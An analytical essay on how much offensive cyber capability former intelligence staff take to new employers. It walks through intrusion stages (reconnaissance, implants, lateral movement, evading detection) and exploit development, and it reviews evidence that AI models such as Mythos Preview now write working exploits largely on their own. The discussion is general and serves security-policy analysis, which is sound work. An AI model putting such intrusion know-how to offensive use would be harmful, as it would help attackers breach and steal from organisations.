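# What Offensive Cyber Capability Leaves an Intelligence Agency with Its Former Staff

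## What does an offensive cyber operation need?

Offensive cyber capability is the combination of tools, vulnerabilities, skills and organisation that lets a state or company break into other people's computer systems. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021) defines it similarly, and includes organisational as well as technical skill. Intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ have spent decades building this capability, but their staff are free to leave. DeSombre and colleagues report that foreign firms regularly recruit former US government specialists. In January 2020, a CIA notice warning former officers against working for foreign governments drew wide attention.

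Whether an employer that hires an agency's former staff also gains the agency's offensive capability depends on how much of that capability the staff carry with them. Companies that develop AI have a stake in the answer because an intruder could copy the weights of a trained model (the learned numbers that make it up). RAND, a US research institute, grades attackers on a five-step scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Judging whether a rich private client, or a state with money and an intelligence service but without decades of accumulated access, could reach the top step by hiring requires some idea of what an operation consists of.

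### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose an intelligence agency wants the design files of a foreign company that builds marine engines. The order of events in this example follows a public talk that Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, gave in January 2016. He divided an intrusion into six stages: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and collecting and removing data (The Register, *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network*, 2016). MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, divides roughly the same process into 15 goals.

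An operation begins before anyone touches a computer, when someone in government wants to know about a private foreign company's engines. Targeting staff propose the company's design office as the target and check that no friendly service is already inside its network. Lawyers confirm that the agency's mandate covers such a company.

The agency then carries out reconnaissance to learn who runs the company's network, whose email accounts matter, how far the network extends and which other systems it connects to, such as a cloud provider's or the controllers for heating and ventilation. Meanwhile, support staff prepare servers, internet addresses and accounts that are hard to trace to the agency. This can be a large job. Smeets (2022) notes in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that an organisation may run a whole set of operations just to take over legitimate web servers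 for later use, and that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

Now the agency needs a way in. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is code that uses such a flaw to do something the system's owner did not allow. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, and it has no patch. People also use the word for an exploit that depends on such a flaw. Once the maker knows, the flaw becomes an N-day, which remains useful until the maker has written a patch and the target has installed it. Smeets gives an average of 150 days for makers of industrial control systems just to produce the patch. Attackers often have to chain several exploits, each opening the way for the next, but against the engine company, one N-day in an office program that an engineer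 has not updated is enough.

The exploit gives the agency momentary access to the engineer's laptop. To keep that access, the operators leave an implant, which is software that stays on a compromised device to maintain access or collect data. (Other writers call it malware or a payload.) The operators send the implant instructions and receive the data it collects through servers and channels called command and control. A simple operation may use a single server, but more mature groups build more elaborate systems so that losing one machine does not end the operation.

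The full designs are on a server, not the laptop, so the operators collect passwords, obtain higher permissions, map the network and move from machine to machine to reach it, while trying to look like ordinary staff. Any of these moves could set off an alarm, so someone has to judge whether to go on, wait or pull out. Smeets recounts that GCHQ went deeper into the network of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages across 2010 and 2011. Once the operators reach the server, they copy the files and send them out through the command-and-control channel. An analyst who understands marine engines then has to check whether they are the right files.

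The agency had already tested the implant on a cyber range, a simulated network for training and testing, because a tool that crashed the engineer's laptop would give the operation away. An outsider would never see this step. The security specialist Dan Geer, whom Smeets quotes, thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter on the target and how to handle it than to find an exploitable flaw.

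### Two ways of listing the parts

Smeets sorts these needs into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure (PETIO) to explain why states struggle to build cyber forces. The Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* aims to trace how capability spreads from one holder to another. It treats capability as a chain of commodities, skills and activities resting on five "pillars", which match Smeets's categories fairly well.

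| PETIO (Smeets) | Nearest pillar (Atlantic Council) | In the engine-company case |
|---|---|---|
| People | Training and support | Operators, linguists, lawyers, an engine specialist |
| Exploits | Vulnerability research and exploit development | The N-day in the office program |
| Toolset | Malware payload development | The implant |
| Infrastructure | Technical command and control | Servers and channels; the cyber range |
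| Organisational structure | Operational management | Choice of target, approval, division of work |

Smeets's categories and the Atlantic Council's pillars match least closely in the infrastructure row. Smeets separates control infrastructure, which attackers use to run a particular operation and usually discard if the operation fails, from preparatory infrastructure, which they keep. Preparatory infrastructure includes cyber ranges and the databases in which an agency maps possible targets. GCHQ, for instance, keeps a database of the computers used by engineers and system administrators in network operation centres around the world, because these people have access to so much else. The Atlantic Council's third pillar covers control infrastructure but little of the preparatory kind, which builds up slowly.

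The entries in the first row also differ. PETIO covers the people an organisation already has, while the fifth pillar covers the training that produces more of them. An employer who poaches ten experienced operators immediately has more skilled people, but its training improves only if those operators are able and willing to teach.

Unlike PETIO, the pillars show which parts of an offensive capability export controls cover. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, currently controls only items in the command and control pillar, according to DeSombre and colleagues. An earlier version also covered parts of the exploit and malware pillars, until researchers and industry objected. Neither version covered operational management or training, because the arrangement applies to technologies, not to skills or organisation.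 A former operator who takes a job abroad without bringing any software therefore falls outside it, although national laws may still apply.

Neither scheme lists intelligence from other sources or legal authority separately, though both matter a good deal in practice. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes the make-up of Britain's offensive cyber unit. The Ministry of Defence contributes operational planning, its laboratory contributes science, and GCHQ contributes global intelligence. SIS, the foreign intelligence service, contributes clandestine technology and its skill in recruiting and running agents. The unit also combines its parent organisations' legal authorities under one command. An operator in such a unit may routinely use all of these resources without owning any of them.

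### The people who are not hackers

Smeets regards people as the most important of his five elements. He means a much wider group than hackers, and he says that technical people are not enough.

His technical roles are vulnerability analysts who search for flaws, developers, operators, testers and system administrators. He also includes front-office support staff, who register accounts or buy capabilities from private companies. Strategists connect the operation to a government goal. He points out that US Cyber Command might wipe an Iranian oil company's server perfectly without changing Iranian foreign policy. Specialists known as targeteers nominate targets, assess collateral damage and keep units from interfering with each other. Linguists and country analysts help predict how people in the target network will react, and technical analysts process the information the operation collects.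 Administrators handle hiring, liaison and the press. Some people work away from computers. In the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic collected intelligence that the United States and Israel used to update and install the malware.

Lawyers train and advise the operators and review plans. During Operation Glowing Symphony, the 2016 US campaign against the Islamic State's use of the internet, they helped to specify the notification plan, the mission checklist and the authorisation process.

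Official staffing lists support his view. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a set of Pentagon briefing slides, includes language analysts, targeting analysts, operations planners and cyber legal advisers among the department's 76 cyber work roles. The category that contains the operators and capability developers makes up 1.2 per cent of a workforce of roughly 175,000, or a little over 2,000 people. The cyber intelligence category, which includes the linguists and all-source analysts, is larger, at 1.7 per cent. Comparing these two categories is more useful than comparing either with the whole workforce, because much of the remainder runs and defends the Pentagon's own systems.

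An employer that is not a Western military may not need everything on this list, since some of it is required only to operate under law. A private client with no scruples can do without the lawyers, the collateral damage estimates and the press office. American University's *Book Review* of Smeets's book describes a related shortcut, the "tools-based" approach, in which states with modest capability and few constraints can use whatever tools they have against whatever target turns out to be vulnerable. This saves a great deal of preparation, but it is little help to a client who wants one particular company's files and so cannot choose the target for its weakness. Operations that start from the target need detailed knowledge of its systems and often tools made to fit them, so this client still needs analysts and testers.

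Some evidence also suggests that founding a unit is easier than using it. By Smeets's count, more than 40 states had publicly set up a military cyber command, but only seven had carried out cyber effect operations, his term for those that disrupt or damage something. The figure of seven understates how many states can steal data, because espionage is a different and often less demanding task.

### What one person could walk out with

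These parts can be sorted by who holds them into three kinds, a distinction that neither scheme makes. Some capability is written knowledge, such as manuals, tool documentation, published exploits and the free video courses that teach standard testing software. Anyone who obtains this material gets most of the benefit. Some is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to balance on a bicycle. The rest belongs to an institution and may be property such as servers, a legal power, or a routine spread over so many people that no one knows the whole.

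Rebecca Slayton gives a good example of tacit knowledge in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. Engineers pass on much of what it takes to run an industrial control system without writing it down. An attacker can't get that knowledge by hacking, which is why the planners of Stuxnet needed human spies. Her example concerns the victim's knowledge, but presumably much of an attacker's know-how is unwritten too. A thief who copies an agency's files gets its tools and manuals but not the judgement of the people who used them. A recruiter can get that judgement by hiring those people, but may not get the tools or manuals.

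A simple test for any part of an operation is whether one person could take it with them when they leave, and whether it would still work elsewhere. The US Department of Defense's *Cyberspace Operator*, the official description of what an operator must know and do, lists many things that pass both parts of the test. Knowledge of networks, the ability to avoid detection and a sense of when to suspend or abort an operation are, at least on paper, as useful to a new employer as to the old one. Whether they remain as useful in a new setting in practice is a question for theories of how expertise transfers.

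According to the same description, operators must also know where to find the documentation for their tools, how the organisation tests and releases those tools, and what earlier records show about a particular target. A person can remember all of that after leaving, but most of it is of little use without the tools, the testers and the records. Remembering how a good release process worked could still help someone build another.

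Former staff cannot take servers, cyber ranges or intelligence from other services with them, and their legal authority ends with the job. Someone could copy a target database, but the copy would begin to go out of date as soon as the agency's collectors stopped updating it. One departing operator cannot bring the colleagues who reviewed the plan and read the foreign-language email, but a client who hires eight people from the same unit may get part of a working routine as well as their individual skills.

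Exploits and implants are code, so they can be copied perfectly, and the copies work well enough outside the agency. Security and criminal law are what keep them inside. DeSombre and colleagues note that the Russian, North Korean and Chinese governments later obtained EternalBlue, an exploit allegedly made by the US. But a copied exploit loses its value as targets install the patch. Someone who can find the next flaw and write the next exploit is worth more to a new employer than the copy, provided that one person really does have all the skill required.

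## How much of exploit development is personal skill?

Much of exploit development is personal skill. A researcher who can find a flaw and turn it into working code keeps that ability after leaving an agency, and a small number of such people do a large share of the publicly visible work. Colleagues and test equipment matter more in the later steps, and a rich employer can buy the equipment. The skill is becoming less scarce because AI models have been able to do a good part of the work since 2026.

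### From a flaw to a working exploit

Researchers usually find flaws by reading code. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes this as slow, manual work that requires a detailed understanding of the product. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 27 million lines of code, so a researcher also needs a sense of where the programmers are likely to have made mistakes.

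FFmpeg, a software library that many video services rely on, contained a slip of this kind. The program divides each video frame into parts and keeps a table of which part each block of pixels belongs to. One number in the table meant that a block belonged to no part. A malformed video could contain a frame with so many parts that one of them received that number, and the program would then write data outside the memory reserved for it. The error dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that every human reviewer and automated test missed it until a model built by their company, Anthropic, found it.

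An attacker may not be able to use a flaw like this. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. A researcher has to judge this early because the whole job takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product, according to DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees. Someone who keeps choosing flaws that can't be exploited will produce very little, however well they write code.

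Then the developer has to make the exploit reliable, since the attacker may get only one attempt. Success can depend on how the target's memory is arranged at that moment, so the developer must find a way to control the arrangement or make the exploit work despite it. This also depends mainly on the developer's own knowledge of the target system.

Chaining exploits is more often a job for several people. A modern web browser confines a web page's code to a sandbox, an enclosed area with few permissions, and the operating system restricts the browser in turn. An attacker may therefore need one exploit to run code inside the page, a second to get out of the sandbox, and a third to take control of the machine. DeSombre Bernsen notes that not all exploits fit together, and that a company missing one may go to a broker for it. A former agency developer who was superb at browser exploits but relied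 on a colleague for the operating system would also lack part of the chain.

Testing depends most on the organisation. Someone has to try the exploit against every version of the product that the target might be running. This can be cheap for Windows, since a tester can run many versions as virtual machines on ordinary computers, but for phones or network equipment it means buying and maintaining a collection of devices. More cautious customers want more testing, though DeSombre Bernsen notes that this gives the product's maker more time to find and repair the flaw. A private client may therefore be happy to accept the risk of less testing, even if that alarms a developer used to an agency's standards.

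The experts whom DeSombre Bernsen interviewed estimate that thousands of people worldwide can find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, but that the number who could learn to do it well is in the low hundreds. They also estimate that most vulnerability researchers leave the trade within ten years. These are guesses about a secretive business from about thirty interviewees. DeSombre Bernsen discloses that many of them are her current or former colleagues and one is her husband. If the estimates are even roughly right, employers recruit from a very small pool that keeps losing experienced people.

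### A few people with a large share of the results

Bug bounty programmes, in which software companies pay outsiders to report flaws, provide better data on how unevenly this skill is spread, because the companies publish who reported what. Benincasa (2024), in *From Vegas to Chengdu*, a study for the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, used these records to identify China's best vulnerability researchers and where they work. He assembled 7,870 reports to Microsoft, 3,750 to Google's Android programme and 6,167 to Apple, marked each as Chinese or not, and counted them by company and team. For Microsoft and Android, he could also count them by person. Chinese researchers found 27 per cent of the flaws reported to the three companies between 2017 and 2023.

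Within that share, the same few researchers appear repeatedly. The security company Qihoo 360 had at least 19 research teams, but only a few of them reported many flaws. Yuki Chen made 68 per cent of the reports to Microsoft from 360 Vulcan, one of the best teams. Guang Gong reported nearly all of the Android flaws credited to another team, 360 Alpha.

These researchers' job changes are more revealing. Chen left Qihoo 360 in 2020 to help found Cyber Kunlun. Reports to Microsoft from his old team then dropped sharply, while those from Cyber Kunlun rose, with Chen responsible for 62 per cent of them. Zinuo Han, who had made over half of his team's reports to Android, also left Qihoo 360, and the phone maker OPPO later became the largest Chinese contributor to the Android programme, mostly through his work. Benincasa's ETH report has Han moving to OPPO in 2020, but *From World Champions to State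 Assets* (Benincasa, 2024) has him spending a short time at Alibaba first, joining OPPO in 2021 and improving its results from 2022. If the second account is correct, a star researcher may need a year or so to become productive in a new job.

A third researcher, Peng Zhiniang, joined the company Sangfor as chief technology officer in late 2020. The number of flaws Sangfor reported to Microsoft then rose sharply, and the company came third in China's main hacking contest in 2023. Peng may have achieved this by building a good team rather than finding the flaws himself, which would make him more valuable to an employer that wants a lasting capability.

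These moves are the best available evidence that exploit-related skill belongs to people more than to companies, but there are other possible explanations. Chen took several teammates with him, so his effect can't be separated from theirs. Benincasa thinks US sanctions on Qihoo 360 probably contributed to the decline in its reports. A 2021 Chinese rule that requires companies to give the state any zero-day within 48 hours may also have changed what researchers chose to report. The name on a report may not show who did the work, either. Benincasa thinks 360 Alpha might have had more than 40 members, and it is unlikely that only one of them contributed.

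A bounty report must show that a flaw is real and usable, but it doesn't need to include a tested exploit that works on many versions of a product. Bounty records are therefore better evidence of skill at finding flaws than of skill at making exploits reliable or chaining them. They also omit any flaw that a researcher kept secret or passed only to an intelligence service.

Colleagues matter too. *Study club, labor union or start up*, which examines rankings from 85 Chinese bug bounty platforms, finds that hunters on teams are more than twice as productive as those who are not. Some of that difference is probably because good hunters find it easier to join teams. But teammates can also share ideas and check each other's work, and a specialist hired alone would lose that help.

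Public hacking contests also indicate that the skill is scarce. At Pwn2Own, an annual contest in Canada, Chinese teams won 13 per cent of the prize money in 2014 and nearly 80 per cent in 2017. China then barred its researchers from competing abroad. In 2022 and 2023 nobody at the contest tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel, which Benincasa attributes to the missing Chinese teams. This suggests that very few people elsewhere could do it, although some who could may have preferred to sell their exploits to governments.

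If a few people produce most of the results, the number of former agency staff an employer hires is a poor measure of what it has gained. One developer as good as Yuki Chen may be more valuable than ten average ones. A recruiter can look up Chen's record, but intelligence agencies do not publish rankings of their exploit developers. Their former colleagues know which ones were exceptional, so the first good hire from an agency may be very valuable just for knowing whom to approach next.

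Employers also can't assume that a brilliant exploit developer knows how to run an operation. Benincasa writes that in China, elite researchers find flaws and contracted hackers use them against targets. These hackers rarely appear in contests or bounty records. He suggests that they may be less skilled at attacking Western products, though he calls the evidence thin.

### Habits that follow an author between customers

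If exploit development depends on personal skill, one author's work should be recognisable even when different customers use it. Cohen and Itkin, researchers at the security company Check Point, showed in 2020 that this was true of two people who sold Windows exploits.

Cohen and Itkin started with a small program from an attack on one of Check Point's customers. All it did was give malware that was already on a computer full control of that computer. It was so unlike the rest of the malware that someone else had probably written it. They listed its peculiarities, searched for other programs that shared them, and attributed exploits for 11 flaws to a seller nicknamed Volodya. Five of the 11 flaws were zero-days at the time. The same method led them to five exploits by a second seller, PlayBit.

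Some of the habits that identified the exploit writers were very small. Most of Volodya's exploits, unlike PlayBit's, wait a fifth of a second before they do anything. Volodya also repeated the same programming error in one exploit after another. The most convincing comparison is between their exploits for the same flaw, because both sellers had the same problem to solve. PlayBit's code collected far more information about the victim's version of Windows than Volodya's did, and the two used different methods to gain control.

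Volodya's customers included the makers of banking malware, several ransomware groups, and Fancy Bear and Turla, two groups that researchers commonly attribute to Russia. Volodya's habits stayed the same across all of them, but the code improved. Between 2015 and 2019 it became tidier and handled small differences between versions of Windows better, so a later employer would have got a better developer.

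This is good evidence that working habits belong to a person, but it doesn't show that the person would do equally well in a new organisation. Volodya and PlayBit seem to have worked independently and only changed customers. Either nickname may also refer to more than one person. Cohen and Itkin could study only exploits that someone had caught, so their sample probably excludes work by the most careful state developers.

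*Exploit Developer Spotlight*, a second article by Itkin and Cohen (2020), describes a case in which the habits partly disappeared. Someone had adapted PlayBit exploits to fit a shared framework, a common structure for exploits by several authors, and the framework's conventions replaced some of PlayBit's telltale features. A developer who moves from an agency to a company with its own framework might similarly stop writing recognisable code while remaining just as skilled.

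### AI and the value of the specialist

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair their software before models of similar ability became widely available. Carlini and colleagues describe why the company was worried. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web-page code but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine and had a complete exploit by morning.

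Anthropic has an interest in making its product, Mythos Preview, sound powerful, so outside analysis is useful. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit construction, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI concludes that the improvement in exploit development was real.

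It found the improvement in discovering flaws much harder to establish. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

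The difference between finding a flaw and turning it into a dependable exploit matters to anyone hiring. AI was already good at finding flaws, but developing dependable exploits still required people with scarce skills. Mythos Preview made its clearest advance in exploit development.

Newer measurements support this. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two harder tests built by academic researchers. One of them, *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. It divides the path from triggering a flaw to full control of the engine into 16 abilities. Mythos Preview reached full control with 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so with any of them in the standard set-up. For one flaw, the known public exploits worked only some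 of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It followed a plan that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed and dismissed as too complicated.

The other test, *ExploitGym* (2026), contains 898 real flaws. For each one, the model receives a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and must produce a working exploit. Within a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The designers estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow a full exploit, which means Mythos Preview solved a little over a quarter of the solvable problems. The conditions were easier than in a real attack, because the flaws were already known and the main security protections were off.

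Models may do well on such tests because they have read about the flaws before, but prior reading can't explain all their results. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models in five software environments that had never been public and found that performance varied widely between systems and types of flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 21 Windows patches released after its training data ended, without the source code. The model identified what the patches repaired and produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon.

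Taken at face value, this means that a client can replace the hired specialist with a subscription. RAND's research shows how quickly AI became more useful to beginners. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised RAND trial in which 157 lower-skilled people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) say that AI gave participants in RAND's earlier work no statistically significant advantage, and that they almost never solved the harder challenges. They find that by April 2026 AI agents had made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The earlier participants had to act on an assistant's advice, whereas an agent carries out the steps itself.

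Restricting the best models slows this down only for a while. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of the published evidence, finds that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. Within months, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, could do the first two. Confirming a flaw, as the review uses the term, can mean only showing that it is real, which falls well short of building a reliable exploit chain. But a private client who needs a model that no company can monitor or switch off already has one for finding and confirming flaws.

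There is also a good case that AI makes experts more valuable. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 security testers by experience and gave one tester in each pair an AI assistant. Everyone had eight hours to break into the same test network. The assisted testers produced more valid findings and reached more of the network, though the highest scorer worked without AI. The same AI working alone didn't get into any internal machines. These results show that a capable person can get much more out of a model than it achieves by itself. However, the study tested breaking into a network, not writing exploits, and it used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so it can't show what a stronger model would do alone.

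Skill at exploit development seems to depend partly on experience with AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that expert users at a live hacking contest gave their AI assistant more technical detail and got better results, while novices' poor instructions led to errors. The study focused particularly on expertise with AI, which a developer who left an agency five years ago may not have.

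On balance, AI has already replaced much of specialists' work on known flaws in popular software. A model can try thousands of ideas for exploiting these flaws at little expense, because a crash or a change in permissions shows immediately whether an idea worked. Specialists are probably still valuable for work on unusual devices that someone has to buy and take apart, and for deciding whether an exploit is reliable enough to use on a target that can be attacked only once. Even Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit for one of its best finds, a flaw in the software that separates customers on a shared cloud server.

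Originality may become more valuable too. Yu and colleagues found that testers who used the same model tended to attack in similar ways. If attackers and defenders rely on similar models, they are likely to find similar flaws, which the defenders can repair. Lbath and colleagues report that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, although the time between disclosure and attack has not noticeably changed. Someone who can direct a model towards something that nobody else's model is examining would then have an advantage that access to the model alone does not provide.

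All this lowers the cost of a competent exploit for a rich client but gives little advantage, because rivals and defenders can buy the same help. The client still has to carry out the rest of the operation.

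## Do tradecraft and operational discipline travel with the operator?

Operators who leave an agency keep the judgement they gained from running operations, and most discussion of zero-days understates its value to a new employer. They keep less of their discipline, because in an agency it depends partly on other people who review plans, notice mistakes and can stop an operation. They also know how their old employer works, though many of the details soon go out of date.

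Tradecraft means the methods operators use to reach a target and avoid discovery, and operational discipline means keeping to those methods even when an operation is going badly or a client is impatient. The evidence about both is weaker than the evidence about exploit developers, because there is no public list of which operators got into which networks to match the bug bounty records. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials' talks, job descriptions and operations that went wrong.

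### What an experienced operator can judge

The operator who has got into one engineer's laptop at the marine engine company has no map of the network and must work out which machines matter, which have been forgotten, and who looks after them. The US Department of Defense expects its operators to be able to assess the technical abilities, habits and skills of a target's administrators. An administrator who checks the logs every morning is much more dangerous to the operator than one who is responsible for forty offices and always behind. Someone who has seen many networks can probably tell the two apart from small signs that a beginner would miss.

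There are usually several ways to reach the server that holds the designs, and the quickest may also be the most likely to set off an alarm. The operator has to predict how the agency's tools will behave on a particular machine, since security software, logging or even a restart can affect them. The operator also has to weigh the consequences of discovery, because if the agency is using the same implant against ten other targets, exposing it at the engine company could damage all of those operations.

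Knowing when to stop may be the hardest judgement to teach. The department also expects its operators to recognise and handle "non-standard events". An instructor can list warning signs, but an operator who notices a server responding a little slowly still has to decide whether that is one of them. Operators never get the files if they stop too readily, but waiting too long loses them their access and perhaps their tools.

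This sense of when to stop may not suit a new employer. A large agency can often abandon one target because it has other sources of the same information. A private client who wants one company's files has no such alternative and may press the operator to continue. The operator's judgement is as good as before, but a client with different priorities can now overrule it.

### Persistence and zero-days

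In the talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, the source of the six stages of an intrusion, Joyce (2016) argued that outsiders overrate zero-days. He said that with any large network, "persistence and focus will get you in" without them, and that other routes are easier, less risky and often more productive.

He explained that attackers put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed it and the people who protect it. The designers know which technologies they meant to use, while the attackers find out which ones are actually there. Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System* gives several of his examples. If a company's network passes 97 checks and fails three obscure ones, a state attacker will look for those three. If a supplier asks the company to open its network for a weekend so the supplier can repair some equipment, an attacker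 may have been waiting for that opportunity.

Joyce had reasons to play down the NSA's stock of zero-days. He was speaking to defenders, who can do more about weak passwords than about unknown flaws, and an audience member asked how the agency would regain trust after reports that it had undermined the security of US systems. But other evidence supports his view. Smeets cites a 2016 study by Jason Healey of Columbia University, which concluded that the US government was probably keeping dozens of zero-days a year, not hundreds or thousands. Smeets also describes how the Russian group Sandworm blacked out parts of Ukraine in December 2016 with the help of a known flaw in Siemens equipment.

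Experts reached a similar conclusion almost ten years after Joyce's talk. In October 2025, Dartmouth College brought together thirty people from government, industry, universities and venture capital to discuss how private companies support US offensive operations. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus report in *From Chaos to Capability* that a large portion of real operations do not need a novel zero-day. Participants from several industries said that stolen passwords, human error and weaknesses in suppliers could often produce similar results at very little cost. US Cyber Command has set aside a small part of its 2026 budget for "low-equity" tools, which are cheap and replaceable.

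The roundtable's finding needs some qualification. Much of the reasoning behind it concerns careless opponents, such as criminals who misconfigure their own servers. Spotting such mistakes quickly is different from breaking into a particular company that has made no obvious ones. The participants also accepted that some missions will always need rare and stealthy exploits, which were becoming more expensive to find and maintain, though they met before Mythos Preview made exploit development much cheaper. The meeting was also partly about finding more offensive work for private companies, so some participants had a stake in the kind of quick, cheap operation that companies do well.

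Still, Joyce and the roundtable are convincing about large, ordinary networks. Their case is weaker for a small system with few users and attentive defenders, where an operator needs more than patience. Joyce himself said that the NSA's nightmare was a device that records unusual network activity, together with a clever administrator who actually reads the records.

If they are right about most networks, an employer who judges recruits by the exploits they can write will undervalue operators. AI probably makes this mistake more serious for now, because exploits for known flaws have become so easy to obtain that choosing when to use one matters more than having it.

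However, persistence also depends on the employer. Joyce said "we" put the time in, referring to an organisation that could pay people to study a network for months without any result. A rich client could also afford this, but might not want to. An operator whose new employer expects results by the end of the quarter will have to take risks that the NSA would have avoided by waiting.

### Who keeps the operator disciplined

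Some discipline is habit. An operator who has spent years recording every action, checking every file transfer and thinking about what each step might reveal will probably keep doing so in a new job, at least for a while. But the US Department of Defense also relies on procedures. Its operators explain their plan before a mission, including how they intend to avoid discovery, and review what happened afterwards. They are supposed to report mistakes and poor tradecraft to their leaders. Senior operators check the quality of others' work, but only at or below their own certification level.

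Review by a colleague helps because people are bad at noticing their own shortcuts. A tired operator who is close to the right server may accept a risky step that a rested colleague might reject. A newly hired agency veteran can explain this to a client and write the rules for a review, but the client still needs a second person with the skill to find the mistake and the authority to stop the operation.

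Legal checks may have a similar effect, although that is not their purpose. Smeets notes that lawyers need many conversations with leaders and operators before they understand a proposed operation well enough to approve it. An operator may discover a flaw in a plan while explaining it to a lawyer. A private client who skips legal review saves time but loses this chance to find flaws. Coordination with other teams is harder to replace, because an operator working alone can't know that another group is already in the same network and about to attract the defenders' attention.

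All this checking makes agencies slow. Participants at the Dartmouth roundtable agreed that the US government, working without private companies, could not act fast enough to exploit short-lived mistakes on the scale it needed. According to DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, the government is slow to hear of an opportunity, to approve action, or to act once it has approval. Former agency staff in a small company could therefore be more effective than they were in government against targets that are vulnerable only briefly, but they would also make more decisions that nobody had checked.

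Training is easier for an employer to acquire by hiring. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examines interactive on-net operators, whose role Cyber Command considers critical and whose training is especially long and expensive. Training and certifying each operator takes from one to nearly three years, and military officials estimated the cost at $220,000 to $500,000. An employer who hires ten therefore avoids $2.2 million to $5 million in training costs. A rich employer may value the years saved more than the money.

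A certificate doesn't prove that an operator has much experience. Army officials told GAO that some officers left the military soon after completing the training. The Navy and Air Force required three years' service after the training, which is about one assignment. *CYBERCOM 2.0* (Sutton, 2026), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, describes a system in which operators rotated out after a basic qualification. The Pentagon now plans longer tours and careers that let people master one area. Until those reforms have had time to work, a recruiter who hires a former military operator may get someone with excellent training but only a few years of real operations. Civilian agency staff may well have stayed longer in one job.

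Sutton also describes how the Pentagon plans to keep good operators effective. It intends to give its teams their own headquarters and intelligence support so that administrative work does not distract them. After each period of operations, teams will have time for training and rest, partly to prevent burnout. A training centre will prepare new courses when opponents adopt new tactics. A private team of five can have talented members but lack most of this support, especially time to rest.

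Planning an operation is also a separate skill from carrying it out. Planners must combine technical knowledge with an understanding of what commanders want, what intelligence is available and how long a tool will take to build. They learn this best by practising with a full staff, and much of that practice is classified. A planner's main skill is coordinating specialists, so a good planner may be less useful to a new employer that lacks them.

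### The case of SandCat

SandCat, the security company Kaspersky's name for a group it believes is Uzbekistan's State Security Service, is a useful test because it had money and good exploits but almost no operational discipline. Kaspersky researcher Brian Bartholomew presented the findings at a London conference in October 2019. VICE's *Researchers Say They Uncovered Uzbekistan Hacking Operations Due to Spectacularly Bad OPSEC* gives the fullest account ("OPSEC" is operational security, the practice of keeping operations hidden).

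Leaked emails show that the Uzbek service spent nearly a million dollars on hacking tools from the Italian company Hacking Team between 2011 and 2015. Kaspersky noticed SandCat in October 2018, when it found an unfamiliar group using known malware on a victim's computer in the Middle East. Kaspersky eventually found four zero-day exploits that SandCat had bought, and the software's makers fixed the flaws.

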